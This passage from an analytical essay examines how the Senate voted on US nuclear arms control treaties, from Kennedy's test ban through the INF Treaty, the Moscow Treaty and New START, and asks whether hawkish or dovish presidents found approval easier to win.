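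Calling Sadat a dove is debatable, because he launched a surprise attack on Israel in 1973. Goldfien acknowledges the war but gives more weight to Sadat's repeated offers of peace. The attack's early successes also gave Sadat military credentials, so he may have had some of a hawk's credibility as well as a dictator's freedom.

#### What two successes can establish

Goldfien chose cases that pair the same types of leader but differ in many other ways. Egypt and Israel shared a border and had a territorial dispute, unlike the superpowers. Soviet power was declining relative to America's, while Egypt had been catching up with Israel. Gorbachev depended more on the party elite than Sadat, who ruled personally. If the same pairing produced peace in such different settings, none of those conditions was essential to it.

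But both cases paired a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove, and both ended in rapprochement. We can't learn from them how often that pairing fails, or whether two doves would have done just as well. Goldfien suggests that researchers next examine all rivalries and count how often each type of leader attempts rapprochement and succeeds.

Reagan's presidency overlapped with four Soviet leaders, but he reached an arms treaty only with Gorbachev, the dove. This suggests that a hawk's credibility is not much use without a willing partner, though Reagan's own approach also softened over the same years, which may partly explain the treaty. Goldfien similarly argues that in today's rivalries, a dovish leader in Moscow or Beijing could matter as much as a hawkish one in the West. For limits on AI, that makes Xi Jinping's preferences as relevant as an American president's.

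### Why Gorbachev gave up so much

Gorbachev's concessions in 1987 went well beyond the package. In April he agreed to include shorter-range missiles. George Shultz, Haig's successor as secretary of state, wanted the new SS-23 covered too. The Soviets said it could fly only 400 kilometres (about 250 miles), which would have put it below the treaty's lower limit, but Gorbachev gave way, and his army destroyed 239 of them. He offered stricter inspections than the Americans were ready for. He also proposed eliminating both classes of missile worldwide, including those in Asia, before Shultz had any authority to accept.

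Gorbachev had domestic reasons for wanting a treaty. The Soviet economy was in dire condition, and Sestanovich argues in *Can Reagan Show Trump How to Save the INF Treaty?* that Gorbachev wanted an international climate that would favour his reforms. Those reasons would have applied whoever was in the White House.

Reagan's admirers give more credit to his military build-up. Their argument is strongest for the missiles in Europe. Moscow feared that the Pershing IIs could destroy its leadership in a sudden strike, and it would have had much less reason to scrap the SS-20s if NATO had deployed nothing. The case for the wider build-up is weaker. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, notes that Gorbachev and two of his senior officials denied that American military power had intimidated them. They had an obvious motive to deny it, but the timing supports them. The Soviets first responded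 to the 1983 deployments by walking out of the talks, and their policy changed only after Gorbachev took power.

NATO planned the missile deployment in Europe while Carter was president, so the idea did not require a hawk, though a hawk may have found it easier to carry out in the face of enormous protests. Reagan's insistence on eliminating both sides' intermediate-range missiles also mattered, because a president who had accepted a compromise in 1982 would not have obtained Gorbachev's concessions in 1987.

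Reagan held out for zero partly because he wanted it. Granieri, in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, argues that Reagan had detested nuclear weapons all along and saw the build-up as a way to become strong enough to negotiate them away. He rejects the common view that Reagan reversed himself after 1983. Kenneth Adelman, who ran Reagan's arms control agency, recalled that conservatives had mocked Carter for wanting to eliminate nuclear weapons, then heard Reagan, their hero, say things that were "really more extreme".

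If Granieri is right, voters who took Reagan for a reluctant signer misread him, as they could have misread Nixon in 1972. Reagan's reputation would still have helped him. But a hawk who had wanted to abolish these weapons for years is a poor guide to what other hawks would do. Haig had wanted to leave each side with some missiles, and Nixon and Kissinger had doubts about eliminating them all once Moscow was ready to agree. Abolishing these missiles under a hawkish president would therefore have required Reagan in particular, as well as Gorbachev.

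### Whether a Democrat could have won the vote

With 98 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes. Kreps and colleagues record that 98 per cent of voting Democrats and 91 per cent of voting Republicans supported it, or about 51 Democrats and 42 Republicans. A Democratic president who submitted the same text and kept all 51 Democrats would have needed 15 Republicans, roughly a third of those voting. Obama won 32 per cent of voting Republicans for New START in 2010, when the parties were further apart. A third in 1988 looks attainable, especially for a treaty that most Republican voters liked and that made the Soviets destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans did.

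Under a Democratic president, the margin could still have been thin. On one late amendment, 28 senators voted to exempt cruise missiles with conventional warheads from the treaty. Most of them went on to support Reagan, but they might have voted no under a Democrat, and five more opponents would then have been enough to defeat the treaty. Dole would have had less reason to change his mind and support it, and Reagan himself might have been campaigning against it, as he had against SALT II.

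A Democrat would probably have had to make concessions to win the last few votes, most likely the ones conservatives were already asking for. The Heritage Foundation's *Whither the Spirit of Washington?* called for the treaty to be followed by "buttressing measures", including the modernisation of 3,250 nuclear shells, bombs and other tactical weapons that NATO could keep. A Democrat who promised to fund these measures would have had a good chance of getting the treaty approved.

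It is less certain that a Democrat would have had this treaty to submit. A more dovish president might have accepted the compromise Nitze brought back in 1982, settling for a more modest limit five years earlier. But Moscow rejected that compromise too, and no American president, hawk or dove, could have had either agreement until Soviet leaders changed their minds.

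## George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty and Obama's New START

In May 2002 George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or Moscow Treaty, which limited the nuclear warheads that each country deployed on long-range missiles and bombers. In April 2010 Barack Obama and Putin's successor, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START, which covered the same weapons and stayed in force until February 2026. No other pair of treaties comes closer to being the same agreement brought to the Senate by a hawk and a dove. The Senate approved Bush's treaty by 95 votes to 0 after he conceded almost nothing, and Obama's by 71 to 26 after he promised billions of dollars for nuclear weapons.

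### How similar the treaties were

| | Moscow Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | January to May 2002 | April 2009 to April 2010 |
| Deployed strategic warheads | 1,700 to 2,200 by the end of 2012 | 1,550 within seven years |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | No limit | 700 |
| Weapons on bombers | Each side chose how to count them | One warhead per bomber |
| Inspections | None of its own | Up to 18 a year |

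New START was less strict than its lower ceiling suggests. According to estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the United States had 1,652 warheads on missiles in 2010 and another 500 weapons for its 94 bombers, or 2,152 in all. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, which lowered the total to 1,746 without removing any weapons. The United States then had to take about 200 warheads out of service to reach the limit of 1,550. Kreps and colleagues note that by some counts the Moscow Treaty made deeper cuts, though neither treaty required either country to destroy warheads.

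Bush had wanted to make the cuts without a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, he announced in November 2001, before the talks began, that the United States would cut its arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads. He offered to put this in writing but thought a handshake would be enough. Putin wanted a legally binding agreement, as did Joe Biden and Jesse Helms, the senator who had led the resistance to the INF Treaty. Biden and Helms insisted that any agreement come to the Senate. Bush agreed to a treaty once it was clear that the text would not interfere with his plans.

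The Senate vote on the Moscow Treaty fits poorly with the theory of the ratification premium, in which senators distrust a president who would cut weapons whether or not the rival does. Bush had announced that he would cut regardless of what Russia did, and no senator voted against the treaty. His reputation as a hawk may have protected him from that distrust, but his cuts were also easy to reverse, because the United States could keep the warheads in storage and redeploy them.

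### The vote on the Moscow Treaty

Democratic Senator John Kerry called the Moscow Treaty "as flimsy a treaty as the Senate has ever considered" (Kucia, *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays*). The treaty set no timetable before the final deadline and added no new way to check Russia's compliance. The administration replied that inspections under START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, would continue until 2009, and that relations with Russia were good. In *Statement on Senate Ratification of the Moscow Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reductions*, Bush (2003) wrote of a "fundamentally new era".

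Kerry proposed an amendment on verification, which lost by 50 votes to 45. Another Democrat, Carl Levin, proposed one requiring the president to consult the Senate before withdrawing from the treaty, which lost by 50 to 44. Biden helped to defeat both amendments. In return, the White House accepted the conditions that the Foreign Relations Committee had already added, which mainly required annual reports and were about the only concession Bush had to make.

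Kerry then voted for the treaty, which the Senate approved 95 to 0 on 6 March 2003, with five senators absent (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress*, 2003). Kreps and colleagues give the date as 7 March, and their table of treaties lists a vote of 94 to 0 in 2002. Biden thought the reductions did not go far enough but were "better than nothing".

Even a hawk whom nobody trusts has an advantage in winning votes for a treaty. The treaty's critics tend to think it does too little, but they will still vote for it if the alternative is no treaty. Many critics of a dove's treaty would prefer no treaty, because they tend to think it does too much.

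### The objections to New START

Missile defence caused the most trouble. New START's preamble recognised a relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. Russia also declared that the treaty could work only if the United States did not improve its missile defences "quantitatively or qualitatively", according to the Hudson Institute's *New START and Missile Defense*. The treaty's only restriction on missile defence was a ban on converting existing missile launchers to fire interceptors, which the United States had no plans to do. Moscow had attached a similar warning to START I but stayed in that treaty when Bush abandoned the ABM Treaty.

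John McCain, the Republican Obama had beaten in the 2008 presidential election, tried to remove the passage in New START's preamble linking offensive and defensive arms. He lost 59 to 37, according to The Hill's *Senate ratifies long-stalled nuclear arms treaty with strong bipartisan support*. Yet McCain had voted for the Moscow Treaty, whose preamble also pointed to such a link by citing a 2001 statement in which Bush and Putin called offensive and defensive systems "interrelated subjects".

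Other critics complained that New START did not limit tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons, of which Russia had about ten times as many as the United States. The Moscow Treaty had not limited them either. Critics also said that New START's inspections were weaker than START I's, since American monitors would no longer be stationed outside the missile plant at Votkinsk. But START I's inspections had ended when the treaty expired in December 2009, so defeating New START would have left the United States with no inspections at all.

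The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, denied that Republicans had a double standard and argued that the two treaties differed dramatically. Two of the differences matter. When senators approved the Moscow Treaty, American inspectors were still working in Russia under START I, whereas New START had a new inspection system for senators to examine. Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, so a senator could reasonably have trusted Russia in 2003 but not in 2010, whoever was president.

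### Kyl, Corker and the former officials

Obama had 58 Democrats and independents in the Senate, so he needed nine Republicans. Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Senate Republican, seemed to matter most. He had fought arms control treaties for years, and his Republican colleagues more or less left the bargaining to him. Lamar Alexander of Tennessee said, "When he talks, we listen." Administration officials had at least 30 exchanges with Kyl between August 2009 and November 2010.

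Kyl wanted more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised them $80 billion over ten years. In November, after the Republicans gained six Senate seats in the midterm elections, he raised the figure to about $85 billion. On 16 November Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish with the treaty before the new Congress arrived. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START* quotes a Senate aide as saying that "the price for New START just went up".

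Waiting would have meant persuading more Republicans and going back through the Foreign Relations Committee, so Obama decided to press for a vote without Kyl. He left the $85 billion on offer because other Republicans wanted it too. Kyl therefore got the concession without having to endorse the treaty. In Kreps and colleagues' model, the side payment and the treaty take effect together or not at all, so the model leaves out the danger that a dove's opponent will take the concession and withhold support.

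Obama turned to people outside the Senate for support. On 18 November he appeared with Henry Kissinger, James Baker and Brent Scowcroft, who had held senior posts under Republican presidents. In December, secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents published a joint article supporting the treaty. Defence secretary Robert Gates and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged approval in the last days before the vote.

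Kreps and colleagues identify Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican more conservative than the pivotal senator, as the endorser who took Kyl's place. Corker looks less decisive in the Arms Control Association's account. In mid-December the Senate voted 66 to 32 to begin debate, with nine Republicans in favour, which was already just enough for a two-thirds majority. On 21 December Alexander, who had said that Republicans listened to Kyl, announced his support, and Corker and four other Republicans followed within hours. By then senators had heard from so many informed hawks that no single endorsement may have been essential.

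Holding the vote after the midterms but before the new Congress met probably helped as well. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) argues that this timing gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to defy their party.

On 22 December, every Democrat present voted for New START, as did both independents and 13 of the 39 Republicans who voted. Kerry, who led the fight for the treaty, had told reporters the day before that "70 votes is yesterday's 95".

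### Distrust of a dove or hostility to a Democrat

Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, told Kreps in a 2015 interview that Bush could have asked legislators to trust him, but that they "did not trust that Obama had made the best, smartest deal he could". Jeff Sessions, a Republican senator from Alabama, similarly argued the day before the vote that people who believed in eliminating nuclear weapons would not negotiate effectively in tense situations. Kyl complained that Obama was so eager for a deal that the Russians "get everything out of it".

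These remarks are the most direct evidence that Obama's reputation hurt him. But the worry they describe is that he bargained badly, not that he would sign even though Russia was going to cheat. They also come from people with reasons to prefer this explanation. McFaul had worked for Obama, and distrust of the president is a more flattering explanation for the difficulty than faults in the treaty. If Sessions was voting no to deny a Democrat a victory, he could hardly have said so.

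Most of the Republican opposition to New START came from senators who had voted for the Moscow Treaty seven years earlier. Of the 24 senators who voted on both treaties as Republicans, 15 supported Bush's and opposed Obama's, including Kyl, Sessions and McCain. The other nine supported both. Among the 15 Republicans who voted only on New START, 11 opposed it, a somewhat higher share.

Those 15 senators may have distrusted a dove, wanted to deny a Democrat a success, or changed their opinion of Russia after its 2008 war with Georgia. To separate the first two explanations, we would need a similar treaty from a hawkish Democratic president or a dovish Republican one, and the Senate received no such treaty in these years.

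There are some hints that party mattered a good deal. Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START* reports that nearly every former Republican secretary of state and defence supported the treaty. They no longer had to answer to Republican voters or Senate leaders. Scowcroft called the opposition "baffling" and accused senators of playing politics, as Krepon recounts in *Senate Irreconcilables and New START*. Some Republican senators also wanted Democrats to shelve votes on immigration and on gay people in the military, issues unrelated to whether Russia would comply.

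Concessions won over few of the leading opponents. The Senate accepted two of Kyl's amendments on modernisation and one on missile defence that McCain sponsored with Corker and Joe Lieberman, but Kyl and McCain still voted against the treaty.

This evidence is inconclusive, because many of the former officials had negotiated arms treaties themselves and may have been less hawkish than the senators of 2010. The amendments also changed the Senate's resolution of approval rather than the treaty, so a senator with a sincere objection to the treaty's text could still have opposed it.

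### What Obama paid

Obama won the two-thirds Senate vote needed to approve New START despite uneasy relations with Russia and opposition from Republican Senate leaders. This makes the treaty a convincing counterexample to the strong claim that only a hawkish administration could sell arms limits with a rival, although the limits it set were modest.

The $85 billion overstates what the votes cost Obama. The Arms Control Association describes the promise of May 2010 as an increase of $10 billion over ten years, which implies that the government would have spent about $70 billion anyway. The extra money from November brings the increase to roughly $15 billion, or $1.5 billion a year. The true increase could be higher, because Obama's officials knew long before May that they would need Republican votes and may have raised their earlier plans to win them. Congress had already required the administration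 to send a modernisation plan along with the treaty.

That plan also included $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. Many of these were ageing, so any president would have had to replace much of the force or let it shrink. Two days before he signed New START, Obama's administration published a policy review that kept all three. Donald Trump's administration reaffirmed that decision in 2018, and it would probably have wanted the new weapons even if the Senate had never voted on New START.

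The Senate did make it harder for Obama to change his mind. Its resolution, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), required him to certify that he intended to modernise or replace all three kinds of delivery system and to seek full funding for two new weapons facilities. He also had to certify that the United States would keep developing its missile defences. If Congress provided less money than planned, he had to say whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest.

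Obama's concession for New START was real, though smaller than it looked. He accepted that the arsenal needed modernising but said that the spending went beyond what he would have chosen. Bush only had to promise some reports. The comparison is decent evidence that a Democrat had to concede more than a Republican for a similar treaty, but weaker evidence that he had to concede more because he was a dove.

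The bargain also gave Democrats grounds to demand Republican support for arms control. In 2018 Robert Menendez, a Democratic senator, said that bipartisan support for modernisation was tied to continued arms control, and Corker agreed that the Senate had linked the two in 2010.

The fight may have hurt Obama's later negotiations more than his budget. Krepon wrote after the vote that it had turned a modest treaty into a cause célèbre and hardened Republican opposition to nuclear arms control. *Duma-Senate Logjam Revisited* (2019) likewise dates the collapse of the bipartisan consensus to 2010. Obama wanted his next treaty with Russia to also cover tactical weapons. He would have had to win over many of the same senators to get it approved, and he had already promised them the modernisation money.

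## Kennedy's and Clinton's test bans, and the count of all treaties

Two Democratic presidents before Obama asked the Senate to approve a ban on nuclear testing. In 1963 senators approved John F. Kennedy's Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19, and in 1999 they rejected Bill Clinton's Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, with 48 in favour and 51 against. Kennedy's easy win counts against the idea that doves struggle to sell arms limits only if he was a dove, and he had campaigned as a Cold Warrior. Clinton's defeat had several causes besides his reputation on defence.

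### Why the Senate approved the 1963 treaty

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Kennedy had wanted to ban underground tests too, but they are hard to detect from abroad, so he also wanted to send inspectors to the Soviet Union. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev believed Kennedy would accept two or three inspections a year, got his colleagues to agree to that number, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, this removed the need for inspections, and the negotiators finished in 12 days.

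Leaving out underground tests also made the treaty easier to sell. Other tests were easier to detect from outside the Soviet Union, so senators could rely less on Kennedy's opinion of Khrushchev. They also thought the country could tolerate some risk. In a Senate speech preserved in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a supporter observed that all but one of the committee's witnesses believed the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons.

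Harris (1963), in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, reported that most of the public favoured a ban before the talks began. Kennedy still set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban to campaign for the treaty. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and disarmament campaigner who had carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, organised it. He planned the campaign with the White House and debated Edward Teller on television. Wittner gives the committee some credit for the vote, but support was already at 73 per cent, so the committee may have done more to keep opinion steady than to change it.

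The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that a treaty would cause "euphoria" and lead Americans to lower their guard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, they demanded four safeguards in return for their support: an aggressive programme of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better ways to detect Soviet violations.

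On 9 September Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, the Democratic and Republican leaders in the Senate, asked Kennedy to put his commitments in writing. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, gave them eight assurances. These covered the safeguards and other points, including that the treaty would not stop a president from using nuclear weapons in war. Dirksen had announced before Kennedy released the letter that he would vote for the treaty. The New Zealand newspaper Press (1963) reported that he expected the letter to be "extremely helpful" in calming other senators.

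Kennedy gave up little by making the assurances. He said they restated what his officials had already told the committees, and the underground tests he promised were already under way. But the assurances reduced what the treaty achieved. The National Security Archive notes that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. In 1971 a Pentagon official said that without those tests, the country's newest missiles would have been at best a fraction as effective against defended targets.

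Kreps and colleagues call Henry Jackson, the Democratic hawk who later troubled Nixon and Carter, a crucial endorser of the 1963 treaty. Kennedy could not count on his support. The Miller Center's *Meeting on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty with Senator Henry “Scoop” Jackson* describes a recording from 9 September in which the two men discuss how far, if at all, Jackson would support it. Jackson eventually voted for the treaty.

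"Crucial" may be too strong, though. On 29 July, before the treaty was signed, officials were predicting 80 to 83 votes, according to a Reuters report in Papers Past's *Test Ban Treaty*. To defeat it, opponents would have needed to win over 15 of the 80 senators who voted yes. Time's *Foreign Relations* judged that only the size of the majority had ever been in serious doubt. But the officials may have been assuming that the Chiefs would end up supporting the treaty. Richard Russell and John Stennis, two Democrats with great influence on defence, opposed it anyway, and if the Chiefs and Jackson had joined them, opponents might have been able to win the 15 votes.

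### Whether Kennedy was a dove

Kennedy ran for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. According to The New York Review of Books, General Nathan Twining told Kennedy that he did not believe in this "missile gap", but Kennedy and Jackson kept campaigning on it. Soon after the election, Kennedy's defence secretary told reporters that there was no gap. When the Soviets resumed nuclear testing in 1961, Kennedy quickly ordered American underground tests. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, he tells the British prime minister that he had to show allies and Americans that the country could meet its own needs. In 1962, he forced Khrushchev to withdraw missiles from Cuba.

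But seeking a test ban was consistent with Kennedy's record. According to the Raab Collection, a dealer in historical documents, he had supported one since 1956 and had taken a strong stand on it in the 1960 campaign. In June 1963, in a speech that drew on a draft by Cousins, he called for "a strategy of peace".

Kennedy most resembles the moderate in Kreps and colleagues' model, who wants an arms limit but would not cut weapons if the rival were going to cheat, and so has no credibility gap. His victory is therefore good evidence that a Democrat could easily sell an arms limit in 1963, but weak evidence about doves. He may also have avoided a harder test by never signing a comprehensive ban. If he asked for more inspections partly because he expected senators to insist on them, he would have struggled to sell that ban.

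### Why the Senate rejected the 1999 treaty

Clinton signed a comprehensive test ban in September 1996. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the treaty would have made an existing policy permanent. Clinton sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, would not consider it until the Senate had voted on changes to the ABM Treaty and on the Kyoto Protocol, a climate agreement, neither of which Clinton had submitted. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* describes what followed.

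In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators asked Helms to hold hearings on the treaty. In September one of them, Byron Dorgan, threatened to hold up the Senate's other business until it considered the treaty. Bower (2008) writes in *An Invitation to Struggle* that the Democrats did not realise Jon Kyl (who later bargained with Obama over New START) had been quietly gathering votes against it since the spring. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, knew he could defeat the treaty and offered a quick vote, which the Democrats could hardly refuse after demanding one so publicly.

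The agreement of 1 October gave the Senate 12 days to consider the treaty. It allowed 18 hours of debate and one amendment from each party's leaders. Committees held three days of hearings, whereas the INF Treaty had received 23 days of hearings and nine days on the Senate floor. The short schedule left Clinton little time to find out what undecided senators wanted and offer it to them.

#### Verification and the stockpile

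Critics doubted that the United States could catch a country that cheated. They pointed out that the CIA could not tell whether Russia was secretly running small tests in the Arctic. Clinton replied that the treaty would provide 321 monitoring stations and a right to request inspections. His officials argued that any test too small to detect would not matter militarily.

The other worry was whether American weapons would remain reliable without testing. The government was spending $4.5 billion a year on a programme to maintain them by other means. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, objected that the programme would not be fully operational for another ten years, while the ban would be permanent. The directors of the three weapons laboratories warned of "uncharted waters", but then clarified that they supported the treaty, provided that the Senate adopted safeguards and the programme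 was fully funded.

Clinton offered six safeguards, partly modelled on those of 1963, and the Joint Chiefs again supported the treaty on that basis. But the first safeguard in 1963 had been vigorous underground testing, which a comprehensive ban would forbid. Clinton had to offer the maintenance programme instead, and senators who doubted it would work had little reason to treat it as a concession. A broader arms limit is harder to sell partly because it leaves fewer military activities that a president can promise to expand.

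#### The missing endorser

No Republican hawk in the Senate reassured the others. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had helped Clinton win approval for a chemical weapons treaty in 1997, voted against the test ban. Helms told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2000) that four former CIA directors, including two who had served under Clinton, and two former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs opposed it. Six former defence secretaries also opposed it.

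Clinton's best-known supporters included his defence secretary, the former Republican senator William Cohen, and the serving chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Both worked for Clinton, so sceptical senators had a reason to discount their advice. Obama did better in 2010 by also recruiting Republicans who had left office.

Lugar's vote is the best sign that some of the opposition was sincere. He had worked with Clinton two years earlier, and Bower describes him as a noted supporter of arms control.

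#### After impeachment

In February 1999 the Senate had acquitted Clinton in an impeachment trial. Bower argues that many conservatives saw the treaty as another way to punish a president they despised. Salon's *Nuclear spanking* (1999) reported that people saw the vote as Republican leaders deliberately embarrassing Clinton. Lott denied that partisanship played any role and said thoughtful senators had found the treaty fundamentally flawed.

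The attempts to postpone the vote support Bower's view. On 12 October, 62 senators signed a letter saying they would prefer a delay. Democrats held only 45 seats, so at least 17 of the signers were not Democrats. But changing the schedule required all 100 senators to agree, and a small group including Helms and Kyl refused. Clinton also refused to rule out bringing the treaty back before he left office. Democrats then tried a procedural motion that needed only a simple majority. Lott did not approve of Republicans supporting it, and it failed by 55 votes to 45.

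Party loyalty therefore explains why the Senate voted when it did, but a delay might not have saved the treaty. Even if all 62 senators who wanted a delay had later supported ratification, Clinton would have been five votes short of the 67 he needed.

It is also hard to know how much Clinton's views on defence mattered. Anger over his conduct in office, unlike suspicion that he would sign a bad agreement, would have hurt a hawkish Democrat just as much. International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999) records that many opponents said they supported the existing pause in testing. They could have meant this in good faith, because the country could end the pause at any time.

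Waiting for a hawk would not have helped the treaty's supporters in the short term. A Republican president might have been able to sell it, but George W. Bush, the leading candidate for the Republican nomination, came out against it a week before the vote, and so did his rivals.

### Counting the treaties

Kreps and colleagues count fifteen major arms agreements since 1945, some with Moscow alone and some with many countries. The table groups them by the party of the president who signed.

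| Agreement | Signed by | Senate vote | Result | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Democratic presidents** | | | | | |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Kennedy, 1963 | 1963 | 80–19 | 83% | 76% |
| Outer Space Treaty | Johnson, 1967 | 1967 | 88–0 | 100% | 100% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Johnson, 1968 | 1969 | 83–15 | 88% | 80% |
| SALT II | Carter, 1979 | None | – | – | – |
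| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton, 1996 | 1999 | 48–51 | 100% | 7% |
| New START | Obama, 2010 | 2010 | 71–26 | 100% | 33% |
| **Republican presidents** | | | | | |
| ABM Treaty | Nixon, 1972 | 1972 | 88–2 | 98% | 98% |
| Interim Agreement | Nixon, 1972 | 1972 | 88–2 | 96% | 100% |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Nixon, 1974 | 1990 | 98–0 | 100% | 100% |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | Ford, 1976 | 1990 | 98–0 | 100% | 100% |
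| INF Treaty | Reagan, 1987 | 1988 | 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
| Conventional forces in Europe | George H. W. Bush, 1990 | 1991 | 90–4 | 100% | 90% |
| START I | George H. W. Bush, 1991 | 1992 | 93–6 | 98% | 88% |
| START II | George H. W. Bush, 1993 | 1996 | 87–4 | 100% | 91% |
| Moscow Treaty | George W. Bush, 2002 | 2003 | 95–0 | 100% | 100% |

Some of these figures differ from those in Kreps and colleagues. They date the votes on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, conventional forces and START I to 1970, 1992 and 1994, which are the years those treaties took effect. The Senate voted in March 1969, November 1991 and October 1992. George H. W. Bush was therefore still president when the Senate approved START I, but Kreps and colleagues mark it as approved under a Democrat. As with the Moscow Treaty vote, they date the signing of New START a year early, to 2009. They also give Democratic support for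 New START as 90 per cent, but every Democrat who voted was in favour.

The Senate approved all nine agreements signed by Republicans and four of the six signed by Democrats. This apparent Republican advantage rests on only two failures. Democrats signed both agreements in 15 of the 105 possible pairs, so if two of the fifteen agreements had failed at random, regardless of the president's party, there would be a one in seven chance that both were signed by Democrats.

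The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The Senate took 16 years to approve Nixon's Threshold Test Ban Treaty and 14 to approve Gerald Ford's companion treaty on peaceful explosions. It approved them only after the United States had renegotiated the terms for checking compliance. If any agreement that waited more than ten years for approval counts as a failure, Republicans failed with two of nine and Democrats with two of six.

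### How each party votes on the other's treaties

The parties' votes differ more clearly than the outcomes. Democratic senators' support for Republican presidents' agreements ranged from 96 to 100 per cent, while Republican senators' support for Democratic presidents' treaties ranged from 7 to 100 per cent.

In a Senate split 50–50, a Democratic president who kept every Democratic vote would need 17 Republicans, or 34 per cent of them. Obama won 33 per cent, and succeeded because his side held 58 seats. A Republican president who could count on nearly all the Democrats would need fewer than 20 Republicans.

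But the president's reputation may explain little of the pattern. Democrats may support arms limits whoever signs them, and Republicans may have opposed Clinton's and Obama's treaties because opposing a Democratic president had become politically useful.

The large gap between the parties is also fairly recent. Republicans were only seven or eight percentage points less likely than Democrats to support Kennedy's test ban and Lyndon Johnson's Non-Proliferation Treaty. The large gaps came in 1999 and 2010, after the parties had moved apart. This suggests that party explains the difference, but the presidents' reputations could also explain it. Kennedy and Johnson, who sent half a million troops to Vietnam, were seen as more hawkish than Clinton and Obama.

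Treaties that one party's president signed and the Senate voted on under the other party's president provide some evidence. In 1996, under Clinton, 91 per cent of Republican senators voted for START II, so they did not automatically reject whatever he submitted. But George H. W. Bush had signed the treaty, and opposing it would have meant repudiating their own party's work.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Kreps and colleagues leave out, also came from Republican administrations but was harder to get through the Senate. Reagan's and Bush's administrations negotiated it, and Bush signed it. Bob Dole had supported it, but in September 1996, while running against Clinton for president, he said he had reservations. Clinton withdrew the treaty two days before the scheduled vote. After the election Dole supported it again, and in April 1997 the Senate approved it by 74 to 26, with Republicans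 split 29 to 26.

The election explains Dole's reversals better than distrust of doves does, because a Republican president had signed the treaty and Clinton was in office throughout. Clinton did make concessions between the two attempts, so other Republicans may have had better reasons than Dole to change their minds.

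## Hawkish presidents who left agreements or reached none

Kreps and colleagues' count of fifteen agreements omits hawkish presidents who reached none, and it still includes treaties that a later hawk abandoned. George W. Bush signed the Moscow Treaty after giving notice that he was leaving the ABM Treaty. In nearly six years as president, Donald Trump has signed no nuclear arms limit, left two agreements and let a third expire.

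### Bush and the ABM Treaty

Nixon's ABM Treaty allowed either side to leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, arguing in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Bush, 2001) that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states, and that the old hostility with Moscow was gone. The September 11 attacks helped him make this argument, but Rusten (2010) recounts in *U.S. Withdrawal from the Antiballistic Missile Treaty* that Bush had already made missile defences a priority by May, within four months of taking office.

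Bush could probably have kept a looser version of the ABM Treaty. Boese reports in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* that Vladimir Putin said Russia had been ready to modify it, but that American officials would discuss only how the two countries might leave together. Putin called the withdrawal a mistake and implied that Russia would then regard START II as dead. Russia renounced START II the day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Bush's father had signed that treaty, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, so a hawkish president's decision ended agreements that two earlier Republican presidents had made.

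The decision to leave the ABM treaty did Bush little political harm at home. In a poll taken that week, 58 per cent of Americans agreed with it and 31 per cent disagreed, according to Ipsos' *America Speaks Out On War Against Terrorism Issues*. Even among Democrats, 41 per cent agreed. Democrats controlled the Senate, and Carl Levin and Joe Biden objected that the treaty was not yet preventing any test the country needed, but leaving did not require a vote. The next June, Senator Russ Feingold tried and failed to open a debate on the withdrawal, according to The Nation's *Denied Permission to Sue, Feingold Still Pushes ABM Treaty Fight*. The Arms Control Association reported that a judge dismissed a lawsuit by 32 members of the House, who decided not to appeal. The judge drew on a 1979 Supreme Court decision in a case about whether Carter could end the defence treaty with Taiwan.

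The logic of biased advice implies that voters could learn little about the treaty from Bush's decision to leave it, since he would have wanted to leave anyway. But he did not have to persuade them. A president needs the votes of 67 senators to enter a treaty but can, in practice, leave one without the Senate's approval, so a hawk who dislikes a treaty can end it without using his credibility.

### Trump and the Iran agreement

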